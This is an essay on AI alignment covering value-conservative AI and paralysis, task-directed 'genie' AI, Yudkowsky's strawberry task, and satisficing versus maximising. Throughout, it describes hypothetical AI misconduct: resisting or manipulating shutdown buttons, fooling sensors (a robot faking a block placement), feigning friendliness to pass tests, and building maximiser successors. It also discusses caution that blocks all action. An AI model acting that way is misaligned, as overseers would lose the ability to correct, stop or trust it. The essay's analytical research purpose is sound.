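# Narrow-task superintelligence as a reply to the paralysis objection

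## The paralysis objection and the narrow-task reply

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for general superintelligence, a machine "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, 2016). Narrow superintelligence exceeds humans in only one domain, and it already exists. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*.

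A longstanding difficulty in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, is that nobody can list everything people care about. A powerful system working from an incomplete list could do great harm. One cautious design, called here a value-conservative AI, does not need a complete list. It abstains or asks whenever a choice would create situations on which human values are unclear.

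The paralysis objection is that a value-conservative AI would find nearly every significant action doubtful and so be useless. The narrow-task reply is that people can avoid asking the AI to judge doubtful situations by giving it bounded, well-specified jobs that affect little that anyone cares about, such as making a copy of a strawberry and then stopping. Both names are coined here, but the ideas are older.

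### How caution could stop everything

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) gives a usable version of the cautious rule. An AI should prefer solutions that people have used and approved before, or that it has good grounds for thinking permissible. If it has no such solution, it should choose something robustly permissible, which may mean doing nothing where that is safe, or ask humans for help.

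Suppose a hospital asks a system that follows this rule to reduce deaths from heart disease. If the system is about as able as a good cardiology department, its options are drugs, operations and advice on diet, which people have long practice in judging. A superintelligence might also be able to grow a heart that keeps its owner alive for three hundred years, or scan a dying patient's brain and run the mind on a computer. Human values took shape in a world without that last option. People who agree about bypass surgery disagree or have no view about whether the patient survives as the copy, so the AI abstains.

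So far this is only prudence. The objection gets its force because the ordinary options turn out to raise unsettled questions too. A superintelligence can foresee that an excellent new heart drug would, over decades, change the balance between old and young and what they owe each other, and people have no settled view of that either. It can also see that choosing the drug means leaving the brain scan undone, so even the conventional choice involves a judgment about the strange one. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because patients die whom it could have saved. On this picture, greater foresight gives the AI more reasons for doubt.

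A toy case on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that holds much of the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking, has the same structure. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, someone has a concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fall under it while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" both fit those answers, but they disagree about 9. Past human judgements may likewise fit several rules that disagree about a new situation.

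More learning would reduce the doubt without removing it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who favours machines that are uncertain about what people want, as writing of such a machine that "it will never achieve complete certainty". A machine that acts only when certain would therefore never act, unlike one that acts on its best guess, so any workable value-conservative AI needs a threshold for how much doubt is too much.

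Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, raises the objection as a problem of tuning. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* he imagines an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds humans across most fields) that assembles every plan from many small, familiar pieces. Each piece has its own reward prediction, and the designer chooses how to combine these into a score for the plan. If the score is the highest prediction, one attractive piece is enough to get the plan accepted, whereas if it is the lowest, one unattractive piece is enough to get it rejected. Byrnes wants the lowest prediction to decide for ideas such as filling the universe with hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), which would satisfy some of the AGI's values and violate others.

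If doubt about any one piece can veto a plan, larger plans are more likely to be blocked. Suppose, for illustration, that each piece independently has a 2 per cent chance of raising a doubt. A plan of 10 pieces then passes 82 per cent of the time, a plan of 100 pieces 13 per cent, and a plan of 300 pieces about once in 430 tries. Significant actions tend to have many pieces. Byrnes gives no such figures, but he warns that if the detector of doubt fires too easily, the AGI "stops being able to do anything", and that if it fires too rarely, it misses important things. He leaves open how to get it right. This is a weaker claim than saying that paralysis is inevitable. But developers whose system never acts can loosen the threshold until it does, and there is no guarantee that the remaining caution will be enough.

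The AI could ignore small moral doubts only if someone first decided how small they were. Moral philosophers have met a similar paralysis with absolute duties, since a duty never to take any risk of killing would forbid driving to the supermarket. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes that an AI with absolute duties should calculate the expected violation of a duty and round it, so that a small enough expected violation counts as zero. That works for driving because a fatal crash is plainly bad and also unlikely. In the brain-scan case, the AI may know exactly what will happen and still be unable to judge whether it is acceptable. It has nothing to round until someone assigns probabilities to the rival moral views, and assigning them is a large part of the judgement that the cautious design was supposed to make unnecessary.

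Sorting choices into clear and unclear ones takes judgement too. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines a similar rule for people, that they should not build an AI unless they are certain it will not be conscious. The paper considers this rule untenable because it needs a boundary between certain and uncertain cases, and people are deeply uncertain about where that boundary lies. The parallel is imperfect, since a graded threshold could tolerate some misplaced cases. Still, an AI that must also abstain when it is unsure whether a choice is unclear will abstain even more often.

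An AI could avoid paralysis by extending human concepts to new cases instead of abstaining. Stuart Armstrong calls this concept extrapolation. Episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022) illustrates it with the concept of mass, which has to be extended once one learns that the world obeys special relativity. If people could trust an AI to extend "patient" or "death" as sensibly as physicists extended "mass", it would have much less need to abstain. The narrow-task reply is for those who doubt that this will work, or who want something useful from the AI before it does.

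### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom distinguishes four types of AI, and the reply favours some of them over others. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives, which may be long-range. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to a definition from Bostrom's book that a commenter quotes in *Superintelligence 16*. The idea of tool AI came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. LessWrong's *Tool AI* recounts his example of Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user.

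The paralysis objection applies most strongly to a sovereign. A sovereign has to decide for itself, over long periods, what is worth doing, so it repeatedly faces situations that human values do not settle. A genie has to work out only the means, because people choose the ends.

The labels alone do not make a system safe. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom sees only a fine line between genies and sovereigns and thinks each type could more or less emulate the others. He also worries that, in a tool, a strong enough search for solutions behaves much like the pursuit of a goal. The reply therefore depends on how the system works on a job and whether it stops.

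### Yudkowsky's case for task-directed AI

Yudkowsky's version of the genie is the task-directed AI, which carries out a series of tasks that people set and pursues no open-ended goals of its own. A task here is a goal that the AI can fully meet within a limited region of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign.

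The first is that it can ask questions, both before it starts and while it works. This helps only if the system recognises that a situation is ambiguous. *Superintelligence 15* adds that a genie previewing its plan has to summarise, and will mention a troubling detail only if it suspects that the detail might trouble someone. If it is wrong about people's values and does not know how it is wrong, the preview may leave out exactly what they needed to know. Asking also takes time, and people who must understand every decision will slow a fast system badly. Asking goes naturally with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct, change or stop it, but an AI might ask about its plan and still resist being switched off.

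A task-directed AI's powers can also stay limited, because it needs only enough ability for its task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital claims only that this is possible in principle, if the associated safety problems can be solved.

Narrow tasks also end, so the AI has nothing more to do once the job is complete. This advantage disappears if the AI keeps preferring a slightly better or slightly more certain completion, because it can then spend unlimited effort on a job that looked finite.

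Finally, the goal may be simpler to describe. Describing everything that humans value is probably harder than telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other side effects, though that is hard too. Of the four reasons, this one bears most directly on paralysis, because an AI that can do its job without a full account of human values does not need to stop where that account is incomplete.

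According to the page, aiming for a task-directed AI instead of a sovereign "might" lower the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the AI powerful enough for pivotal acts, which are acts large enough to change humanity's prospects. In the comments, Yudkowsky debated the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who doubted that the distinction makes AI much safer. Yudkowsky put more than 50 per cent on a sovereign being a lot harder to build. He also gave some probability to the view that almost all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, in which case going from a genie to a sovereign would add only about 1 per cent to the difficulty. These are one researcher's judgements, not calculations, but the second possibility matters because narrow tasks would then leave nearly the whole problem unsolved.

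The page also names a drawback, moral hazard. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are developing it, whereas whoever commands a task-directed AI faces it for as long as they use the AI, since they choose every task. Yudkowsky advises people to think about sovereigns first and write down all the problems they find, then check which of them become easier for a task-directed AI. He fears that those who start with tasks will dismiss problems too early.

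### The reply in three premises

Below is a reconstruction of the reply as an explicit argument, which makes it easier to test. It uses a new term, "value footprint", for everything people care about that a task would change through its goal, its means or the later use of its result. The heart drug, for example, changes patients' health through its goal, may put volunteers at risk in trials, and changes the age structure of a whole population once doctors prescribe it.

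1. Valuable tasks with a small value footprint exist.
2. People can specify such a task without specifying all human values.
3. A system can be capable enough for the task and yet do no more than the task.

Yudkowsky assumes, more than he argues, that users can find goals that are both valuable and pivotal. This is open to doubt, since a task is usually valuable because it changes something people care about, and more valuable tasks may therefore have larger footprints. Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point. They prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Engineers can verify highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues think that tackling epidemics, poverty and climate change rules out such restrictions. Their proof concerns arbitrary programs, so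 it does not show that a deliberately limited system cannot be checked. They state only briefly, and do not prove, that the important problems rule out these limits, and even one valuable task that a limited system could do would be some evidence against that claim.

The premise about specification rests on Yudkowsky's fourth reason. Its weak point is the phrase "without side effects", because every action changes countless things, and an AI may need to know a good deal about human values to tell a harmful change from a trivial one.

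Confining an AI to its task is difficult because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Even an AI that only has to copy a strawberry is more likely to succeed with spare equipment and an uninterrupted power supply. *Superintelligence 12* reports Bostrom's view that goals which do not lead to indefinite resource acquisition are hard to design, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker is right that intelligence does not supply goals, but Bostrom's worry is about a machine that has already been given one. A bounded task therefore needs limits on the means as well as the end. Two of the control methods Bostrom lists could help. Stunting limits the AI's hardware or data, and domesticity teaches it to act within set constraints.

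All three premises have to hold for the same task. Copying a strawberry seems to have a small footprint but is worth little in itself, while curing cancer is worth a great deal but affects many lives. If some tasks meet all three conditions, a value-conservative AI can do useful work without ever having to settle an unclear question of value. It can then keep refusing to copy the dying patient's mind without being paralyzed.

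## The strawberry task and what it asks for

The strawberry task is to place two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must have matching cells in matching positions, but the molecules inside the cells may differ. Yudkowsky uses it as an example of a task that raises no deep moral question but would still be very hard to give safely to a powerful AI.

An early version of the paralysis objection appears in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Harris, the host, asks why Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would not keep AI safe. Yudkowsky answers that the first law, which forbids a robot to harm people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm, takes priority over obeying orders. Since there is always some tiny chance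 that carrying out an order will let someone come to harm, the robot never obeys one.

Yudkowsky, however, thinks that looking for a better law means working on the wrong part of the problem. He says that getting an AI just to put two matching strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe would already be 90 per cent of the work, "if not 99%". He does not derive these figures, but they explain why he chose an example without moral questions, since it shows how much difficulty remains when those are removed.

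In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares credits him with the task and gives the wording that ends with "and then do nothing else". Soares similarly thinks that working out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it.

### What each clause tests

Copying the strawberry tests the AI's capability. Yudkowsky picked the cellular level because matching it requires the AI to invent its own biotechnology but is still clearly physically possible. A match at the molecular level might not be, since the molecules in a cell never stop moving. A system that can only follow known methods will fail the task, so nobody can explain a success by saying the AI was too weak to do harm.

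Asking an AI to copy a strawberry tests whether people can direct what it does. An AI able to invent new biotechnology could use it in a great many ways, almost none of which would produce a copied strawberry. If the AI does put two matching strawberries on the plate, the people in charge must have had some real influence over what it was aiming at.

Stopping is a test of corrigibility, a property that researchers proposed in 2014, according to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, for AIs whose goals nobody has got quite right yet. Soares allows that an AI might instead stop because it is very well aligned to a "delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". Such an AI would know, for instance, that leaving a refrigerator running counts as doing nothing but posting a guard beside the plate does not.

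Under both explanations, the AI behaves the same way once the job is over, but interrupting it could show which is correct. If told to stop halfway, a corrigible AI would leave one strawberry on the plate, while an AI that merely understood the instruction "do nothing afterwards" might insist on finishing first.

An AI has reasons to do much more than the task. Yudkowsky says it could, for example, build more superintelligences to help with the technology, prevent people from shutting the AI down, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries, all to bring the probability that they are on the plate as close to 1 as possible.

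Soares's essay mostly argues that it would not work to test direction and stopping on a weak system first and add capability later. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", and he predicts that the system's skills will carry over to the new fields while its good behaviour breaks down.

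His reason is that many different training situations teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because a simple logic underlies those lessons, much as the same arithmetic works for apples and for sheep. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goal towards the one its makers intended. And once the AI reasons well enough to see that staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, it has a good reason to resist shutdown, despite its trained habit of accepting it.

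Soares relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people's ancestors to leave descendants, but once people could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. One commenter on Soares's essay points out that humans are far more successful than other apes by any measure of reproductive fitness, so they can hardly have lost the trait that selection favoured. Another says that selection built the brain's reward circuitry and that people then learn their values from that circuitry. On this view, the right comparison for AI is between the circuitry and the values, and the mismatch between those may be much smaller.

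A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capability. It traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much the AI acts on its own and how closely people supervise it, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Supervision is easier to imagine for a bounded task than for an open-ended one. But the strawberry task requires technology that does not exist yet, and people may have trouble supervising work they don't understand.

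### How the goal itself can go wrong

An AI could fail at the task before it causes any side effects, by pursuing something other than strawberries. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* isolates this problem. A goal concept sorts possible states of the world into those that meet the goal and those that do not, and the AI steers towards the former. Here it only has to separate an edible strawberry from a plastic or poisonous one. Arbital sets aside whether the AI mugs someone to get the strawberry and what else it changes along the way. It also sets aside philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" should mean, since people know well enough what a strawberry is when nobody is deliberately trying to fool them.

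The difficulty is that the AI receives only data from its sensors. In an example from Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, one person waves strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam, and a second person in a control room presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI is supposed to learn the goal "strawberries", but the goal "whatever makes the person in the control room press the button" fits the training data equally well. An AI with that second goal might study the person's psychology and find a way to get the button pressed without any strawberries. More examples of the same sort would not help, because the two goals agree on every object the person labels correctly.

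A commenter on the page recounts a case he heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to produce what it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The team seems to have fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its own joints. The story is second-hand, the fix was easy, and the commenter says the case does not show the full difficulty, but it does show that a system can make this mistake without great intelligence. A much more capable system might find an illusion that none of its sensors could expose.

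Arbital suggests using the AI's own model of causes. The strawberry causes the image on the webcam and, through the person in the control room, the button press. Engineers could try to make the goal be about the object in front of the camera, and require that object to have a simple relation to the button that does not go through the person. This would require them to find the parts of the model that represent the object and the person.

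The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on the related problem of locating something inside a model. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* proposes searching for the reason behind correlations in the model's output. Suppose a camera, a scale and a chemical sensor all change their readings together. The reason may be that someone has put down a strawberry, and the AI's goal should refer to that reason instead of the readings. ARC works through the idea for gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of the Game of Life, a simulated world with a few simple rules. It expects the same approach to work in principle for finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory, although a strawberry is a far more complicated pattern than a glider.

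Another approach is to make the AI's idea of the goal narrow. A conservative concept boundary is relatively simple and counts as few things as possible as examples of the concept. In the number puzzle described earlier, the rule about primes is conservative and the rule about odd numbers is not. A list of the four numbers known to belong would be narrower still, but it is not a simple rule. An AI that had seen twenty good burritos and drew its boundary this way would make a twenty-first very much like them. It would not need to have seen a poisonous burrito with a warning label, because poisonous burritos would already fall outside the boundary.

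The same caution can apply to plans. An AI that has watched people cook burritos would cook one too, rather than build it with nanotechnology, unless it had to. In the strawberry task, an AI can be conservative about what a strawberry is, but it has no familiar plan to stay close to, because no one has ever made two strawberries with matching cells.

When several simple concepts fit the examples, the AI could instead notice this and ask which one the user meant. Arbital gives the example of a set of photographs in which all the camouflaged tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the empty forests on cloudy ones. The simplest concept that fits is pixel brightness, but a good system would see that "tanks" also fits and check with the user.

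The commenter with the robot story would replace separate solutions to nearly all of these problems with ordinary learning, in which people reject plans with huge side effects and the AI learns that they dislike such plans. He notes that hand-built solutions have a poor record in AI compared with learned ones. The reply on the page is that a toy system may seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems resemble its training problems, which leaves the dangerous part of the assumption untested. Both sides have a point, and experiments could settle much of the disagreement. But the decisive experiment might come too late, if it is the first use of a system too powerful to correct.

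### Painting all the cars pink

Arbital has a second example. A safe task-directed AI is one that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. What they mean is that it should *just* paint the cars pink, and that word excludes a good deal:

- filling every reachable part of the universe with tiny pink cars;
- painting everything pink, in case some of it counts as a car;
- painting the cars white, because white paint is cheaper and looks pink under pink light;
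- building machines that go on copying themselves after the last car is pink;
- building a second AI that paints the cars and then fills the universe with more of them.

Using white paint under pink light is a mistake about the goal, like the block that only looked slotted. Painting everything comes from seeking complete certainty, and mild optimisation is meant to prevent it. The second AI is a way around any limit that applies only to the first.

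Telling the AI to change as little as possible besides the cars, which is the idea behind impact measures, is an obvious remedy that could backfire. An AI could reduce change by freezing everything within reach, or by altering people's brains so that nobody notices their car is pink.

The AI must also avoid ordinary harms, such as running over people who stand between it and a car or using poisonous paint to save money. It needs an abort button that also switches off any machines it has built, because shutting down the AI alone would leave them working. It should not improve itself or take control of more resources than the painting requires, and it should ask before acquiring new resources or developing new technology.

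The last rule would apply almost immediately in the strawberry task, which requires new technology. The car task needs little new technology, but it would affect every car owner, including those who never agreed to it. A task can therefore be easy to state and have a clear end but still have a large value footprint. The strawberry task comes much closer to what the narrow-task reply requires, at least if one considers only the result on the plate.

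### Objections to the task

A commenter on Soares's essay finds the instruction to do nothing else unclear, since the atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere. Even if the AI did all its research in simulation, the computers would use energy, and it would eventually have to make real DNA or something similar. The commenter also doubts that "identical on the cellular level" is a proper scientific notion. The phrase would need tolerances for the size, position and internal state of each cell.

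Another commenter replies that people could put all the necessary materials in a room, or a football stadium if the AI needs more space. The AI would then have to do the job without large direct effects on the outside world and without deliberately steering it indirectly. Under this rule, gathering materials or running experiments is no longer a sign of failure as long as the AI stays within its supplies. But the rule still depends on what counts as a "large" effect and as "deliberate" steering, which are much harder to measure than physical boundaries.

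The first commenter would prefer a coffee test, in which a simple robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever is there. Anyone could check whether it had affected anything outside the house. The reply is that this robot could be far less intelligent than a system capable of the strawberry task, and that people understand coffee-making well enough to steer the robot by remote control. The coffee test therefore fails as a substitute for the strawberry task, though it would still be a sensible early exercise, since a system that damages a kitchen while making coffee is not ready for a biology laboratory.

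A different critic on the same page argues that an AI with good values would fail the strawberry task on purpose. About 155,000 people die every day, and an AI that cared about human life would not place two strawberries on a plate and then stand by. So full alignment is not enough to pass, and passing might even be harder than achieving the alignment people need.

This is a good objection to using the task as a test of good values. It is a weaker objection to using it as a test of control, because the makers of a task-directed AI want it to leave such decisions to them. They might have excellent reasons, including the fear that an AI's idea of saving lives is subtly wrong. But a narrow task only moves the decision from the AI to the people who wrote the task. Their choice has the same harmful consequence as abstaining in the hospital case, and someone has to accept that consequence in advance.

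The same critic doubts that training would produce a mind that wants one thing and then stops. He compares it to raising a child whose main value was copying a strawberry, which he thinks would be very hard even for someone who understood human motivation deeply. He expects AIs to acquire values roughly as people do, through rewards. A system in a maze might first learn to head for a nearby red exit, and later to plan its way there. Such habits recur, so a system that has learned to bring a puppy into existence will repeat the thinking that produced the first one, plan to make another, and see that it has to survive to carry out the plan.

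*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* offers a partial answer by comparing these preferences to hunger. Evolution shaped people to care a great deal about food, yet most can now satisfy their hunger cheaply, and being hungry is compatible with being a good person. So an optimising process can produce a want that is satisfied for a while. Hunger comes back, however, and people go on to do other things after eating. The comparison makes wants that can be satisfied look natural enough, but it gives little support to the strawberry task's "and nothing else" requirement.

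According to a reader's summary of Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope thinks even the strawberry goal is not that hard in principle. He expects AIs to resemble human minds more than Yudkowsky expects, since they learn largely from human writing. That resemblance might help them understand the request, but it would not obviously help them stop, because people are not especially good at stopping either.

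Yudkowsky and the critic on Soares's page both expect that ordinary training won't produce an AI that copies a strawberry and stops. Yudkowsky concludes that alignment is hard, while the critic concludes that the task is a misleading test of it. Either conclusion is a problem for the narrow-task reply if the AI has to want the strawberries for their own sake, but it might not have to. A task-directed AI could make strawberries on Monday and something else on Tuesday because people asked it to, and its lasting motive would then be to carry out requests as people intend them. Training would have to produce a dependable respect for instructions rather than a desire for strawberries. Whether that is easier is the long-standing question of corrigibility.

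The last objection concerns the copying itself. It may need no leap of intelligence, only an enormous amount of ordinary laboratory work. In an online discussion of the task, one critic sketched how human scientists might go about it:

1. Obtain strawberry ovules, the parts of the flower that become seeds, that are genetically identical and nearly the same in shape.
2. Learn to grow fruit from them away from the plant, as researchers have already begun to do with tomatoes.
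3. Cut the genome down to the minimum that still makes a strawberry, so that less can vary.
4. Grow the fruit in the dark at a constant temperature, supplying growth hormone from outside and perhaps using light to trigger each cell division.
5. Correct the process until it gives the same result every time, then grow two and put them on the plate.

The critic guessed that his plan would take a thousand people a hundred years. Someone objected that tiny differences between cells would grow with each division, so the process would have to measure and correct the fruit as it developed. The critic agreed, and expected the researchers to discover other reasons why the plan would fail as written. In his view, the problem consists of millions of small facts that somebody has to find out.

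If he is right, an AI might pass by doing patient, recognisable science very fast, which would be little evidence about the sharp leap that Soares fears. A short deadline would restore some of the original difficulty, and a century of work for a thousand people is hardly a task of limited time and effort anyway. But slow, recognisable science would suit the narrow-task reply well, since people could follow what the AI was doing and stop it if it strayed.

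### What success would show

Suppose an AI puts the two strawberries on the plate and then, as far as anyone can tell, does nothing. Its makers would have good evidence that they can direct a very capable system at a target they chose, but weaker evidence that it had stopped. They can count cells under a microscope, but they cannot inspect every place where the AI might have left something behind. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI transcript that people cannot foresee everything that something smarter than they are might try. Someone in the Middle Ages who saw the design for an air conditioner would not have known that it cools a room, because it relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered yet. A plan for copying strawberries might contain steps just as opaque.

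An AI with other goals might also pass to gain trust. Yudkowsky points out that convincing people that it is friendly would help an AI pursue a wide range of goals, so a single success under observation cannot rule this out. Success would not show that the AI could handle the brain scan or the heart drug either, since the strawberry task deliberately leaves out the unclear questions of value. Failure would also be ambiguous, because the AI might lack the skill, have the wrong goal, or care too much about the people dying outside the room.

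The task is a test of control, and nobody needs the strawberries themselves. But a system that can build a fruit cell by cell has probably worked out much of how to build other organisms the same way, and that knowledge would remain after the AI had stopped. If people kept the knowledge and used it later, even this task could have a large value footprint. To keep the footprint small, they would have to destroy the AI's notes along with the leftover materials.

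## Goals that can be finished

The strawberry task ends with an order to stop. Whether an AI can follow that order depends partly on how its designers score success, because with some goals that look finite, a little more work always raises the score. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* requires that an AI be able to satisfy a task "as fully as possible" within its limits of space, time and effort. A goal or subgoal therefore counts as a task only if the AI can reach a point where more effort would not satisfy the goal any better. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time.

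### The cauldron

Yudkowsky's standard example comes from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" cartoon. Mickey Mouse commands a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps pouring until it floods the workshop. When Mickey tries to destroy it, it repairs itself and builds helpers that pour more water.

Suppose the broomstick is an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. It then picks the policy, or overall plan of action, with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose also that Mickey sets a deadline, so that the utility function is:

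- U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm;
- U = 0 otherwise.

This looks like a task. It concerns one cauldron, nothing after 1 pm counts, and no outcome can score more than 1. But the broomstick cannot choose outcomes directly. It can only choose a policy π, and the expected utility of a policy is

E[U | π] = 1 × P(full | π) + 0 × P(not full | π) = P(full | π).

Maximising expected utility therefore means maximising the probability of success, which never quite reaches 1. The broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or a memory error might have left it with a false record of pouring the water. Under Cromwell's rule, a principle in statistics, a reasoner should never treat a matter of fact as absolutely certain, so a broomstick that follows it always has some doubt left to reduce. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

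| Policy | Probability of success | Gain over the previous policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron, look once and stop | 0.99 | – |
| Add another bucket in case the first look was wrong | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Also install a second camera and guard the cauldron | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but the utility function has no penalty for using buckets, cameras or guards, so the broomstick prefers the second policy to the first and the third to the second. If the series never ends, the broomstick will put in as much effort as it can, so the goal is not a task.

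LessWrong's *Mild optimization* says that an agent will use up everything within reach if, for every plan, there is a better one that takes one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. That condition can fail, because extra effort can backfire. Another bucket might crack the cauldron, and a broomstick that seized the town's reservoir would have to deal with the townspeople's response. For a weak broomstick, the best policy might well be to pour a little extra water and then leave everything alone. A far more capable one would have more ways to improve its chances and less to fear from the townspeople, so it would no longer show this restraint, even though people would then need it to.

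The deadline helps only partly. Nothing the broomstick does after 1 pm can change whether the cauldron was full by then, whereas a request to fill it "as soon as possible" would let the broomstick go on checking forever. But the deadline doesn't limit how hard the broomstick works before 1 pm. The broomstick also can't be certain that its clock is right. If it has nothing else to do, even a one-in-a-billion chance that it is still 12:59 makes another bucket worth pouring.

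In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford, Yudkowsky separates this from a second fault, which is that the robot's utility function leaves out other things people care about, such as whether the workshop floods and, far more, whether anyone gets killed. These omissions would be harmless if the robot could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, since its utility function and ours both rank full above empty. They matter once it has other options, such as pouring forever.

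An off switch is hard to add. Suppose that pressing a button changes the robot's utility function to 1 if it suspends itself and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot expects to score better with the button unpressed, it will guard the button. If it expects to score better suspended, it will press the button or trick somebody into pressing it. Yudkowsky describes a second attempt, which adds a constant to the suspended score. The constant equals the difference between the best expected scores with the button pressed and unpressed, so the robot gains nothing either way. But the robot then acts as though nobody will ever press the button, and has no reason to keep it connected.

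Penalizing the broomstick for effort looks more promising. If the penalty is 0.001 for each extra step, the second policy in the table is still worth adopting because it gains 0.009, but the third gains only 0.0009, so the broomstick stops at the second. Effort is hard to measure, however. If the penalty covers only the broomstick's own work, the easiest way to finish may be to build a machine that does the rest. A comparison on LessWrong is with a very clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the job because that is less trouble.

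### Accepting good enough

People seldom look for the best possible option. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* cites Herbert Simon's observation that they satisfice, meaning that they take an option that is good enough and move on to the next problem. A satisficing broomstick would follow the rule

accept any policy π for which E[U | π] ≥ 0.95.

All three policies in the table pass. Once the broomstick finds the first one, it can carry it out and stop, because 0.9999 is no better than 0.99 under this rule. Yudkowsky tentatively thinks this is finally a task, because there seems to be no endless series of policies that meet the rule better and better.

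The threshold has to apply to expected utility, because the original utility function already had a ceiling of 1 and the broomstick still had no reason to stop. A threshold without a ceiling causes a different problem, raised in the comments on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). An AI might value paperclips without limit and accept any plan with an expected yield of at least 9. It may then accept a plan with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the expected yield is 10, even though the plan is practically certain to produce none. With utilities of only 0 and 1, as in the cauldron case, a plan this unlikely to succeed cannot meet the threshold.

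Even with both limits, the rule permits far too much because it sets a minimum for success but no maximum for effort or damage. Flooding the whole workshop passes, since it fills the cauldron with more than 95 per cent probability. A policy that fills the cauldron neatly and then destroys the world at 2 pm also passes. Building a maximiser and letting it fill the cauldron passes too, which is worse than the flood because it brings back the agent that the rule was meant to replace.

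### Why a satisficer may not remain one

Armstrong's argument is short. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. Leaving aside cases where others punish maximisers for being maximisers, it follows that

E[U | a maximiser of U is at work] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U is at work].

An AI that can rewrite its own code can thus easily meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. If the job is complicated and the rewrite is simple, rewriting may be the easiest acceptable policy.

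One commenter asked why a satisficer that already expected to meet its target would bother becoming a maximiser. Another gave a case in which a satisficer would have to. Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, and she is about to enter a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because that meets her target, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can meet her target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

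Sally could escape by choosing a whole strategy in advance, "refuse the 9", and sticking to it. This escape is limited, because she would then behave like a maximiser in this game without rewriting anything. Where her existing habits already meet the target, though, she has no positive reason to change. The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for those cases, because the satisficer is indifferent and follows the first acceptable policy its search finds.

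LessWrong describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of building another satisficer but also approves of building a maximiser. That indifference is a flaw in a safety property, and it can cause trouble even without full self-modification. At many points in a calculation, taking the highest-ranking answer is as easy as taking a random good one, and nothing in the satisficing rule favours the random one.

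Requiring expected utility to stay above the threshold forever is also not enough. When a commenter suggested something similar, Armstrong replied that the AI could meet its target once and then blind itself or switch itself off. No new evidence could then lower its estimate.

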